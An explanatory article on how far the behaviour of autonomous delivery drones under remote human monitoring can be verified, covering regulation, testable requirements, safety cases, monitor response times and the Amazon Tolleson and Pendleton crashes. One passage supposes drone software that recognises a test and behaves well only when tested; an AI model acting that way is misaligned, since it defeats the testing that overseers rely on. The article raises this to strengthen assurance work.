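# Autonomous drones under human monitoring: how far their behaviour can be verified across varied conditions

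## What a monitored autonomous drone is and what has to be shown

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft whose software chooses its manoeuvres in flight, within a task that people have set. Companies use these drones to deliver parcels and inspect structures, and police and fire services use them in emergencies. Many of these flights are beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), meaning no responsible person can see the aircraft directly. Instead, a monitor, or remote supervisor, watches on a screen. The monitor may oversee one drone or dozens, and can intervene but does not steer.

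In *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes autonomous drones from automatic ones by how they handle unforeseen events. An automatic drone flies a route that its operator set beforehand, and a remote pilot has to take over if something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle. EASA defines an autonomous drone as one that flies safely without a pilot's help, even in unforeseen emergencies. Taken literally, this definition requires a drone to behave safely in unforeseen conditions before it can be called autonomous, but that safe behaviour is what has to be shown. The distinction also fits working systems poorly. A delivery drone follows a flight plan, which looks automatic, but software draws up the plan and chooses the response to a fault.

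### One delivery, from order to return

Wing, a drone-delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made well over a million deliveries, according to Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*. A customer orders goods in an app and, as the National Air and Space Museum's *Wing Delivery Drone* explains, picks one of several pre-selected delivery spots on the property. Software then computes the route without further input from the customer. Wing says the software uses local weather data, maps of terrain and airspace, and the activity of other drones. The system uploads the route to the aircraft without needing anyone's approval.

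Wing (2021) describes the next steps for a pharmacy order. The drone runs automatic checks on itself and stays on the ground if it detects a fault. Otherwise it takes off vertically, flies to the shop, hovers about 7 metres up and lowers a hook on a winch. A shop worker attaches the package, and no one needs to do anything more until the customer collects it.

The drone climbs, typically to 150 feet (46 metres), and cruises at up to about 60 miles per hour. Noticing other aircraft or obstacles and keeping clear of them is called detect and avoid, and it involves several mechanisms. The flight plan routes the drone around known obstacles and restricted airspace. Drone operators coordinate through a shared traffic-management system. To avoid crewed aircraft, Wing relies on ADS-B, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its position. Much of the avoidance therefore happens before take-off,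 and it depends on accurate maps and on other aircraft broadcasting their positions.

At the address, the drone descends to about 25 feet, lowers the package on its tether, releases it and flies back to its charging pad. If something goes wrong on the way, the drone can return without delivering or make a slow, controlled "contingency landing", aiming for trees or fields where people and traffic are less likely. Staff then collect the drone.

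The monitor, whom Wing calls a pilot in command, sits in an office that may be several states away. Blanks, in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, writes that the pilots have no joystick and see no live video from the drones. They watch the progress of many flights, the weather, other air traffic and the health of the whole system, and they respond to alerts. Their main action is to pause operations. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had Wing pilots work simulated shifts in which a pause kept more drones from setting out. In some shifts, the cue to pause was a single changed line of airport weather code showing that the wind had risen from 12 to 22 knots, and the pilots often took some time to notice it.

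A person decides rather little while the drone is in the air. Engineers made most of the important decisions earlier, when they settled what counts as a fault and where a drone in trouble should try to land. An assessor who examines only what the pilot does during the flight will miss those earlier decisions.

### Approving, stopping and setting the task

"Monitored" covers very different kinds of human authority. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, the software acts unless a person stops it. Someone who only sets the task, as Wing's customer does, has no say after that.

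If the person monitoring a drone is distracted, the drone waits under consent, where the person must approve each action, but carries on under exception, where the person may only object. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which people used simulated remotely operated vehicles to find targets. They performed better under consent than under exception or manual control.

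That is a reason to use consent, but it becomes impractical as the fleet grows. If fifty drones each needed approval once every five minutes, the monitor would get a request every six seconds and would presumably start approving them without reading them. Large fleets, such as Wing's, therefore run by exception.

A monitor's power to stop drones can apply to a whole group or to a single aircraft. DroneXL (2026) describes software from Skydio, an American drone maker, that lets a pilot make all of their drones pause, descend or return to land with one command. The pilot can also take manual control of any one drone with a single click, and is then flying that drone rather than monitoring it.

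American regulators have proposed to do largely without that last option. The Federal Aviation Administration's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says that under its August 2025 proposal, "flight coordinators" would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, by giving high-level commands to automated systems. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the public comments, records the objection that this removes human intervention as a safety backstop. The objection seems strong for operators whose skilled pilots fly one aircraft at a time and could steer it out of trouble. It is weaker for a fleet like Wing's, where the pilot has no camera view to steer by. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December.

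### Nested tasks, and why one person watches many drones

Porat and colleagues describe a 2007 model by Cummings and colleagues that divides operating a drone into three nested control loops. The innermost loop is flight control, which keeps the aircraft stable, for instance when a gust tips it. The next is navigation, which involves following a route, arriving on time and staying out of forbidden areas. The outermost is mission and payload management, which for a delivery company means deciding which parcel goes where and whether to fly at all. Checking that everything works normally applies to all three loops.

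Flight control takes so much attention that a person doing it can do little else. One person can handle several drones only by working mainly in the outermost loop and leaving flight control and routine navigation to automation.

Every command from the outer loop relies on the inner loops to carry it out. An order to return to base needs working navigation, and an order to hover needs working flight control. If a drone drifts because its position estimate is wrong, a monitor who sees the drift may have no command that does not depend on the same estimate. The monitor's power to stop the drone is therefore only partly independent of the software the monitor is supposed to check. Manual control bypasses more of that software, but only for one aircraft at a time.

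Companies accept this to save money. Fewer operators mean less spending on training and wages, as Porat and colleagues note, and the planned volumes are very large. Amazon aims for 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Probes Amazon Drone Crashes Near Phoenix*. If each flight lasts ten minutes and a monitor works 2,000 hours a year, Amazon would need about 42,000 monitors to assign one to each drone in the air, even if they were never idle. With fifty drones to a monitor, it would need about 830. Wing also plans a factory that could build tens of thousands of drones a year, Comoglio (2026) reports in *Wing to Invest Up to $125 Million in Fort Worth Drone Factory*.

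Aviation researchers write the arrangement as m:N, where a small number of remote pilots (m) operates a large number of aircraft (N). Adams and colleagues simulated up to 96 drones in flight under one pilot. Lacher (2025), in *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, summarises the discussions of a working group that NASA convened. Its members thought that more research and testing were needed before anyone could recommend how to fit such operations safely into airspace that other aircraft use. The standards body ASTM describes the human's role as handling only what automation cannot process by itself. This is efficient, but it leaves the monitor with the rare cases that the software has already failed to handle.

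### From observed flights to conditions nobody has observed

Someone who has to approve such a system wants to know whether its behaviour is benign, meaning that it stays within stated limits on harm, place, task and obedience to commands in every condition in which the drone may be used. Those conditions make up the operating domain, which is the stated set of places, weather, traffic, light, radio links and tasks in which the drone has permission to fly. For example, according to DroneXL, the domain for Skydio's multi-drone flights is limited to airspace at or below 200 feet or within 50 feet of a structure, where crewed aircraft rarely operate.

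Call the operating domain D, and call the conditions that occurred while people were watching C. A good record supports this claim:

*In every condition in C, the drone stayed within its limits.*

Approval needs a different one:

*In every condition in D, the drone will stay within its limits.*

C is a finite list of things that happened, while D contains every combination of wind, light, traffic and radio reception that the permission allows, which is more than any fleet will meet. More flying enlarges C, but the lower claim still goes beyond what has been observed. An authority may ask for less, for example that harm be sufficiently rare. That is still a claim about future flights, and a good record supports it only to the extent that future conditions resemble past ones.

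The conditions in which a system is used often differ from those in which it was trained or tested, and this difference is called distribution shift. Wing says it is expanding to nearly 20 American metropolitan areas, and a fleet that built its record in Texan heat faces a shift in its first northern winter. Moving from a simulator to the real world is also a shift. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a research workshop, describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Some of its requirements looked satisfied in simulation, but trials on a physical testbed then exposed the limits of the hardware. A shift need not cause a failure, since plenty of software copes with new conditions, but it removes the grounds for assuming that the software will cope.

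Good observed behaviour can fail to carry over in three ways, and they need different remedies.

In the simplest case, the drone meets a condition it handles badly. Farrell and colleagues describe drones that inspect underground mines, beyond the reach of GPS. After a failure such as a lost signal, the drone has to retrace its path and land safely. Verification means checking that a system meets written requirements like this one. The project used a real drone, laboratory experiments and a simulator with mine settings and obstacles such as people. Suppose the drone retraces its path perfectly in clear air but loses it in thick dust, which the requirement covers but nobody tested. A wider range of test conditions would have exposed the fault.

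Wider testing does not help when the requirements left something out. Suppose rock has fallen across the tunnel behind the mine drone. Software that tries to retrace the drone's path still meets the requirements, so it passes verification. Finding this fault is the job of validation, which checks whether the requirements are right for the use. The requirements may also have been incomplete in Tolleson, Arizona, where two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in October 2025. The crane had gone up about two hours before, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Amazon said that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault, DroneDJ reported, but it added inspections for obstructions such as cranes. If the requirements already included avoiding such obstructions, however, the drones failed to meet them.

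The remaining possibility is that the software never followed the rule the testers thought they were seeing, so it behaves differently when conditions differ from those of the test. Take a drone that has learned from examples to choose emergency landing spots. If every empty spot in its training pictures was a mown lawn, it may have learned to look for flat green surfaces rather than for the absence of people. At test sites with empty lawns, the two rules give identical results, however often the testers repeat the trial. Over a sports field during a match, a drone looking for flat green surfaces would treat the field as a safe place to land despite the players. Unlike the drone with the dust problem, which followed the right rule but couldn't carry it out, this drone carries out the wrong rule competently, so its test record can be flawless. To find the fault, someone has to vary the feature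 on which the behaviour actually depends, or look inside the software. In a more extreme version, the software could distinguish a test from ordinary service and behave well only in the test. This seems far-fetched for a conventional delivery drone, but less so as the software gains a more general ability to interpret its situation.

Verification and validation both contribute to assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system will behave as claimed. Developers usually present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating domain. The mine drone's safety case would link each hazard, such as flying too close to the walls or causing an explosion, to a requirement, and that requirement to the relevant tests.

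Assuring autonomous systems in general is an open problem. The reasons Farrell and colleagues give include unpredictable physical surroundings and components whose inner workings nobody can inspect. EASA excludes autonomous drones from Europe's "open" category, which is for low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation, because autonomous drones need more verification than that category provides for. Any assurance a developer achieves applies only to one version of the software in one operating domain. After an update or a move to a new city, someone has to reassess which of the old evidence still applies.

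## Stating the required behaviour so that it can be tested

"The drone behaves safely around people" is a poor requirement, because two engineers can watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone met it. A test can fail only if the requirement names something measurable, sets a limit on it and specifies when the limit applies. A first attempt for a delivery drone might look like this, with numbers that are only illustrative:

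- The drone stays at least 5 metres from the nearest obstacle, and lowers a package only if nobody is within 3 metres of the spot below.
- The drone stays inside the block of airspace that its permission covers.
- Within 5 seconds of receiving a pause command, the drone slows to 0.5 metres per second or less and holds its position. Within 10 seconds of receiving a land command, it heads for a landing site.
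- The drone releases a package only at the address on the order, and its software performs only actions on an approved list.
- If no valid radio message arrives for 10 seconds, the drone follows a lost-link route that the operator filed before take-off, and stays within 20 metres of it.

The word "pause" needs a definition, because at Wing a pause keeps more drones from setting out, while Skydio's command stops drones already in the air. "Do nothing outside the task" is harder to test, because no tester could try every action it forbids. Listing the permitted actions solves this, since any other action in the flight log is then a failure. A drone's response to a lost link is predictable only if someone wrote the prediction down beforehand. A tester can then cut the link at random moments and compare the flight with the filed route.

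Testers also have to decide which measurements to trust. When they test whether a drone stays inside its airspace, they should take its position from tracking equipment on the ground, because a drone that drifts out due to a wrong position estimate will still record itself as inside.

### A requirement in signal temporal logic

Engineers can remove more of the ambiguity by writing a requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measured quantities change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004. Let d(t) be the distance in metres from the drone to the nearest obstacle at time t, and let the flight last from time 0 to time T. The requirement to stay at least 5 metres away at every moment is then:

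*G[0,T] (d(t) ≥ 5)*

G stands for "always", and the square brackets give the period it covers. A flight log either satisfies the formula or violates it, and robustness measures by how much. For this formula, robustness is the smallest value of d(t) − 5 over the flight.

Suppose the log contains distances of 12, 9, 6.2 and 7 metres. The margins above the 5-metre minimum are 7, 4, 1.2 and 2 metres, so the robustness, which is the smallest margin, is +1.2 metres. If the log also contains a reading of 4.2 metres, the robustness drops to −0.8 metres and the drone has violated the requirement. The mean distance would not reveal this violation, because it is still 7.7 metres.

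Testers can also use robustness to work out how much measurement error could occur without changing the verdict. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 1.5 metres, a result of +1.2 metres doesn't establish that the drone kept its distance. The drone could also have reached the limit between the readings of 6.2 and 7 metres, by flying 1.2 metres closer to a wall and then 2 metres away from it. At 60 miles per hour, flying those 3.2 metres takes 0.12 seconds, so the log would need readings at least that often to rule out a violation.

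A worse problem is that every flight fails the formula if the ground counts as an obstacle, because the drone starts and finishes on its charging pad, at a distance of zero. Someone reading the English version could easily have missed this. The engineer could apply the 5-metre limit only between the end of the climb and the start of the descent, and write a separate limit for the delivery, when a roof or a tree may be close by.

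Commands need a formula with a deadline in it. If v(t) is the drone's speed, the pause requirement becomes:

*G[0,T] (pause → F[0,5] G[0,10] (v(t) ≤ 0.5))*

F stands for "eventually", so whenever a pause command arrives, the drone must slow to 0.5 metres per second within 5 seconds and then stay at or below that speed for another 10. "Always" takes the worst margin in its period and "eventually" takes the best. If the drone slows to 0.3 metres per second by the fifth second and doesn't exceed that in the next ten, the robustness is +0.2 metres per second. The obstacle margin is in metres, so to compare the two, an engineer can divide each margin by its limit. That gives 0.4 for the pause and 0.24 for the obstacle, so the drone came closer to violating the obstacle requirement. A computer can also use these margins to guide a search for flights that fail.

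### Requirements that resist measurement, and hazards missing from the list

Some kinds of harm can be expressed quite well as numbers. According to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, one category of small drone may fly over people only if its impact would injure them less than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) of energy. The threshold is 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) for another category, which has tighter limits on where it may fly. A laboratory can use a dummy to test whether a drone meets these limits. A 5-kilogram drone at 60 miles per hour carries about 1,800 joules, so it would have to slow down or crumple a great deal to qualify.

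Privacy is harder to state as a testable requirement. A company can limit the sharpness of the drone's pictures, when the camera runs and how long anyone keeps the footage, and an auditor can check these limits. They are worth having, but meeting them doesn't establish that the drone respects privacy, because a family might still reasonably object to a camera crossing their garden forty times a day.

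Good judgement is also hard to define as a simple limit. A drone with a failing motor may have to choose between a car park with a few people in it and a pond that looks empty. Testers can assemble a few hundred such scenes, ask experienced pilots to rank the landing sites and count how often the drone picks a bad one. This produces a score, but the pilots will disagree about some scenes, and the next emergency may not resemble any of the scenes tested.

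No formula covers a harm that nobody listed. A low drone might frighten a horse into throwing its rider, for example, while staying within every limit above. Hazard analysis is the organised search for such omissions. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts take each command in the system and ask how it could cause harm if it:

- never came
- came when it shouldn't
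- came too early or too late
- stopped too soon or went on too long

Asking these questions about the land command reveals gaps in the requirements. A monitor who orders the whole fleet to land may not know that one drone is above a motorway. The requirement to obey then conflicts with the requirement to keep clear of people, and the list above doesn't establish which takes priority. It also doesn't establish whether a drone that loses its radio link halfway through a descent should keep descending or climb and follow its lost-link route. Engineers need to settle both cases before anyone can test them.

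*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023) describes a hazard analysis of security flights by the drone company Asylon, in which one remote operator handled several drones. The FAA funded the project, and the team followed an FAA procedure with five steps: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. The treatments became requirements for the drone's automatic behaviour, the operator's displays and alerts, and the crew's training and procedures. An analysis of the operator's tasks also produced a limit of six drones per person. That limit applies to Asylon's system and its security flights, and a delivery company would need to work out its own.

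Hazard analysis has no natural stopping point, and it depends on which hazards the analysts can imagine. Accidents later add to the list. For example, Amazon introduced extra inspections for cranes after the collision in Tolleson.

### What the authorities ask for

A formula determines whether a single flight behaved as required. An authority must also decide how often a fleet may fail, how much to rely on the monitor and what evidence to accept. The American and European schemes differ considerably on all three.

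Part 107, the FAA's existing rules for small drones, limits each remote pilot in command to one drone at a time (section 107.35, reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*). Section 107.31 requires the crew to keep the drone in sight. The FAA's *Part 107 Waivers* lists both sections among the rules that the agency can waive if the applicant explains how the flights will stay safe.

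The rules set no numerical target for waivers. The applicant must convince the FAA that the operation can be safe under the waiver's conditions, and largely defines the monitor's role in its own explanation. Ljungren's team wrote a safety case to obtain both waivers for its flight tests. The safety case gave the human a large role because Asylon's operators could take control at any time. The team checked its safety measures in simulation and then in flight.

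The FAA is not allowed to waive the line-of-sight rule for carrying other people's goods for payment, so Wing and other delivery companies fly under air-carrier certificates and individual exemptions instead.

**The proposed Part 108 rule** would replace much of that case-by-case approval. The FAA missed Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 for the final version, and the rule was still under White House review the next morning (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The details below come from the August 2025 proposal and may change.

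The FAA's proposal controls risk mainly by limiting how many people a fleet can endanger. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) sets out the limits for each kind of flight. With a basic permit, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), in areas that fall within the three least dense of five population density categories. A larger fleet or a denser area would require an operating certificate, which involves validation testing and closer FAA supervision.

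The human monitor is meant to have a small role. DroneXL (2025) quotes the FAA as explaining that the industry already relies on technology rather than human intervention to keep flights safe. According to the Pilot Institute, a training company, the flight coordinator would need no pilot's certificate, only five hours of supervised experience with that drone model. The manufacturer's manual would state how many drones one coordinator may oversee. The FAA would still evaluate each proposal to fly several drones at once, and could ask how the manufacturer set that limit.

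The main evidence about the aircraft itself would be the manufacturer's declaration that the design meets industry standards. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA would have to approve the declaration. The declaration can be no more demanding than those standards. Operators would also have to report their total flight hours and any unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that took a drone into an unauthorised area. The FAA could use these reports to calculate failure rates across the industry, but only after the flights.

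The proposal also changes what "keep clear of other aircraft" means. Drones would have to give way to any crewed aircraft that broadcasts its position. They would have priority over aircraft that don't broadcast, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and in the most crowded areas. According to the Pilot Institute, the proposal would require every drone to detect non-broadcasting aircraft automatically only in the most crowded areas. Ryan reports that AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, wants all drones that fly beyond visual line of sight to have this ability. AOPA has a good case, because a drone could meet the proposal's written requirement and still hit a light aircraft whose transmitter had failed.

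European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. EASA adopted version 2.5 in 2025. Unlike the American rules, SORA has an explicit target of no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. This rate is how often the operator loses control of a drone multiplied by the expected number of deaths each time.

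The operator starts with a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the population density below. Each step in the class represents roughly a tenfold change in expected deaths. A drone 1.5 metres across that cruises at 60 miles per hour over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre is in class 6. The operator might show that most of those people are indoors and lower the class by one, then fit a parachute and lower it by one more. In class 4, the method assumes about one death for every thousand losses of control. To meet the target, the operator may therefore lose control no more than about once in a thousand flight hours:

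*0.001 losses of control per hour × 0.001 deaths per loss = 0.000001 deaths per hour*

SORA combines the ground risk with the risk of hitting other aircraft to set an assurance level from I to VI. The suburban example would be at level III if the operator could show that few other aircraft use the airspace. At low levels, the authority accepts the operator's own declaration for many of the safety objectives. Higher levels require test results or analysis, and then outside verification. At levels V and VI, EASA expects the drone to have a type certificate, which is formal approval of its design.

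SORA gives credit for specific abilities of the human monitor. Crews need suitable training, and someone must evaluate whether their displays suit the task. An operator may lower the ground risk class by one if its staff can watch most of the ground below and route the drone around people. Wing's pilots couldn't earn that credit because they see no live video. A person can also help the drone avoid other aircraft, but under the guidance the drone should respond within 5 seconds of the pilot's command, even where traffic is light.

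**Durability and reliability testing.** The FAA also issues type certificates for drones, and for lower-risk designs it has accepted a long programme of test flights as the main evidence. The American company Matternet received the first such certificate in 2022, for its M2 delivery drone. The manufacturer must fly the drone for a set number of hours without any failure that ends a flight early, causes a loss of control, takes the drone out of its permitted area or forces an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. The number of hours rises with the population density below the drone, for statistical reasons that a later section explains.

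These flights have to cover the range of weights, winds, temperatures, distances and drones per pilot for which the manufacturer wants approval. They must not require exceptional skill or alertness from the pilots. This condition is sensible because an unusually careful test crew could otherwise compensate for a poor design. Separate tests introduce likely faults, such as a lost radio link or GPS signal. The flight hours are evidence about the drone and its pilots together, so a company that later doubles the number of drones per pilot can't simply reuse them.

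### A safety case for one delivery operation

Suppose a company delivers pharmacy parcels by drone over one suburb, in daylight and in winds of up to 20 knots, with one human monitor for every twenty drones. The top claim of its safety case might be that the operation causes no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours and keeps each other type of failure below a stated rate. The table lists the claims that support this top claim.

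| Claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The drone keeps its distance from obstacles, including ones missing from its map | Robustness stays above the sensor error in simulated and real flights | Testing |
| The drone stays inside its permitted airspace | Ground tracking during flights with wind and position faults | Testing |
| The drone avoids aircraft that broadcast their position | Simulated encounters, then staged ones in flight | Testing |
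| Aircraft that don't broadcast are rare along the routes | A traffic survey, repeated each season | Neither |
| Someone notices a misbehaving drone and sends the right command in time | Trials with ordinary staff, twenty drones each and faults they don't expect | Monitor |
| The drone obeys a command that reaches it | Commands sent in every phase of flight | Testing |
| Launches stop when the wind exceeds 20 knots | Trials of how soon staff notice a changed weather report | Monitor |
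| After losing its link, the drone follows the filed route and lands | Link cut at random moments | Testing |
| In an emergency, the drone picks a landing site clear of people | Scenes that pilots have ranked, with people and backgrounds varied separately | Testing, in part |
| The list of hazards is reasonably complete | Hazard analysis, outside review and incident reports | Neither |

Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, describe four stages of testing: simulation of the software alone, simulation with the real flight computer connected, flights in a controlled space such as a netted hall, and flights in the open. The obstacle claim needs simulation because putting up thousands of real cranes is impractical. The claims about commands and lost links need the real flight computer because a software simulation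 may leave out its delays. Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial developers skip the early stages and rely on real flights. Those developers would have little evidence for the obstacle claim.

Stopping a misbehaving drone depends on two of the claims. If the monitor sends the right command in time in 80% of cases and the drone obeys 99.9% of the commands it receives, the intervention works about 80% of the time. Testing the drone's response further would barely change that figure.

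The company can sometimes support a claim by testing instead of relying on the monitor. For example, software could read the wind reports that Wing's pilots were often slow to notice, and block launches. The company would then have to test that software, including what it does when the weather report is late or wrong. Using software to notice a misbehaving drone would be harder, because software can check only for the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought to describe.

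## What a remote monitor can see and stop in time

The pharmacy example assumed that the monitor sends the right command in time in 80% of cases. To find out whether a figure like that is realistic, an assessor has to break it into parts, because an intervention can fail at several points. For a monitor to prevent harm:

1. The failure has to show in the data that reaches the ground.
2. The monitor has to notice it.
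3. The monitor has to choose a command that would help.
4. The command has to take effect before the harm occurs.

Nobody can notice a failure that doesn't show in the data, so the first two steps can share one probability. This gives:

*remaining harm rate = failure rate × (1 − notice × choose × in time)*

Here "notice" is the share of failures the monitor notices, "choose" is the share of noticed failures for which the monitor picks a helpful command, and "in time" is the share of those commands that take effect soon enough.

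Suppose a fleet has ten failures per million flight hours that would cause harm if nobody stepped in. If the three shares are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, their product is about 0.6, so the monitor prevents about 60% of the harm and about four harmful failures per million hours remain. To prevent 90% of the harm, all three shares would have to be about 0.97.

The lowest share offers the most room for improvement. If the monitor noticed every failure, it would remove 67% of the harm instead of 60%. Raising only the "in time" share from 0.7 to 0.9 would remove 77%.

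The formula leaves out harm that the monitor causes. For example, a monitor who misreads a screen may order a healthy drone to land in a street. An assessor should also count these needless commands and add the harm they do.

### Measuring each kind of failure separately

An average over all failures can be badly misleading. Suppose 60 of every 100 failures in a fleet are slow drifts off the route and the other 40 are motors cutting out in the air. If the monitor stops 95% of the drifts and none of the motor failures, it stops 57% of failures overall.

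Now suppose the company expands to a wetter city, where drifts are as common as before but motor failures are three times as common, so there are 120 motor failures for every 60 drifts. Someone who relied on the earlier average would expect about 77 of these 180 failures to cause harm. The true number is 123, and staff training could not bring it below 120.

Testers can introduce one kind of fault at a time into simulated shifts with ordinary staff. They should record when the fault appeared on the screen, when the person reacted, which command the person chose and when the drone responded. A single score for each trial wouldn't show whether a poor result came from the display, the person or the radio link.

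### The time budget

Whether a command works in time depends on two durations. The time available runs from the first sign of trouble in the data to the moment of harm. The time needed is the sum of all the delays along the way. These figures are only illustrative:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The drone's data reaches the monitor's screen | 1 |
| The monitor notices the problem | 4 |
| The monitor picks a command and sends it | 3 |
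| The command reaches the drone | 1 |
| The drone slows or turns far enough to avoid harm | 3 |
| **Total** | **12** |

Four seconds is optimistic for someone watching dozens of drones, and the Wing pilots in the simulated shifts often took longer to react to a changed weather report. Amazon's current delivery drone, the MK30, cruises at up to 73 miles per hour, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. At that speed it covers about 390 metres in 12 seconds, so the monitor would need to learn of an obstacle while the drone was still that far from it.

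The radio link adds a delay in each direction. In this example, halving both delays would save one second, or 33 metres of flight. The gain is modest because the person accounts for more than half of the total delay.

A broken link is worse than a slow one, because the monitor can neither see a failure nor send a command. The link may also break when the drone fails. A drone that drifts behind a tall building may lose its signal, and an electrical fault that stops the motors may also stop the radio. A link that works for 99% of flight time could therefore work much less often when the monitor needs it.

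### Tolleson, October 2025

The collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, show how much depends on the information a monitor has. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, wrote a report on each of the two Amazon drones that hit the crane. An independent website reproduces them as NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA*. Together they give this timeline, in local time:

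| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles from Amazon's delivery centre |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from rooftops and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane goes up |
| 09:40:10 | The second drone switches on at the delivery centre |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone departs, heading north |
| 09:48:08 | The first drone turns east |
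| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data ends about 150 feet west of the crane, at its planned height of about 200 feet |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone departs |
| 09:57:30 | The second drone turns east |
| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, with the second drone about 60 feet up |

The weather was clear and calm, with 10 miles of visibility. The crane operator felt the first impact, stopped work and was investigating when the second drone hit. Both drones' batteries caught fire. The NTSB lists no injuries, although The Washington Times (2025) quotes a police sergeant as saying one person was treated for smoke inhalation.

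The exact course of the collisions is uncertain. The crane reached about 197 feet, and its operator estimated that the drones hit it at 150 to 165 feet, below their planned height. The second drone's last recorded position was beyond the crane, which suggests that it fell after the impact, but according to FLYING it is unclear whether the drone descended before or after hitting the crane.

A monitor probably could not have seen the first collision coming. The drone was on its usual course at its planned height, so a screen displaying its position, height and health would have shown nothing wrong. If the crane had been on the monitor's map, the monitor could have stopped the drone with time to spare, because the drone flew east for 55 seconds before its data ended and the illustrative budget is only 12.

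Amazon's crews scanned for obstructions twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane had been at the site, folded, for nearly an hour and a half when the crews made their morning scan. It went up at least half an hour after that scan and stood for almost two hours before the collision. Crews looking only for existing obstructions would have had no reason to report a parked crane, though they might have reported it if they were also looking for things that could become obstructions.

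More frequent scans would reduce the problem but not solve it. With scans five hours apart, a crane raised at a random time stands for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. Hourly scans would cut that to half an hour, which is still long enough for several flights. Asking building sites to report cranes before raising them would help more, as long as the sites remembered to do it.

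The second collision is harder to excuse. The first drone's data stopped at 09:49:03, and the second drone took off 7 minutes and 22 seconds later. Even without knowing about the crane, a monitor could have prevented that flight by noticing that the first drone had stopped sending data and pausing launches along the same route.

The NTSB's reports don't cover what the monitor saw or did in those seven minutes. The monitor may have received no alert, may have mistaken the silence for an ordinary break in the radio link, or may have known that something was wrong but had no instruction to stop other drones. The remedy would be a better alert in the first case, better training in the second and a new procedure in the third.

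Software could make the pause automatic by blocking launches along any route where a drone has unexpectedly lost contact. This would cause some needless delays. Amazon's drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day, according to a company spokesperson cited in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). If one flight in a thousand lost contact for a harmless reason, the rule would hold up launches on about six routes a day across the whole company, which seems acceptable.

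Amazon, by contrast, said that neither the drones nor their supporting technology was at fault. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Amazon drone deliveries to resume in Tolleson following crash* reports that this statement came only a day after the collisions and was based on an internal review. The statement could be true in the narrow sense that every part worked as designed. The design would then have allowed drones to fly at the height of a crane for hours after the last check for cranes. The MK30 also has equipment for sensing and avoiding obstacles, but it didn't keep either drone away from a large steel object in clear daylight.

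AOPA, the private pilots' association, told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem". The crashes were seven minutes apart, which supports AOPA's view, because a system that took the first crash into account would not have launched the second drone.

The NTSB has not settled the question, so Amazon's statement remains the company's judgement of its own system. The copies on NTSB Reports are factual reports and give no probable cause, the NTSB's formal finding on why an accident happened. The technology site Slashdot still listed the crane collision among open federal investigations in late November 2026.

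### Pendleton, December 2024

Two MK30 drones crashed at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, and no monitor could have prevented either crash once it began. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, gives the fullest account. Shortly before 10 a.m. on 16 December, a drone dropped a package at a dummy house and flew back to its landing pad. It was 217 feet (66 metres) up when it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, another drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres).

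The drones measured their height with lidar, a sensor that times the reflections of laser pulses. DroneDJ (2025) reports that a software change made the lidar more sensitive, and that in rain the lidar falsely indicated that the drones were on the ground. The software then shut down the propellers, as it should after a landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause for one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

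Sources disagree about whether rain played a part. Bloomberg describes light rain and cites NTSB documents, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Anyone trying to reproduce the lidar fault needs to know what caused it, but the disagreement doesn't affect how long a monitor had to respond.

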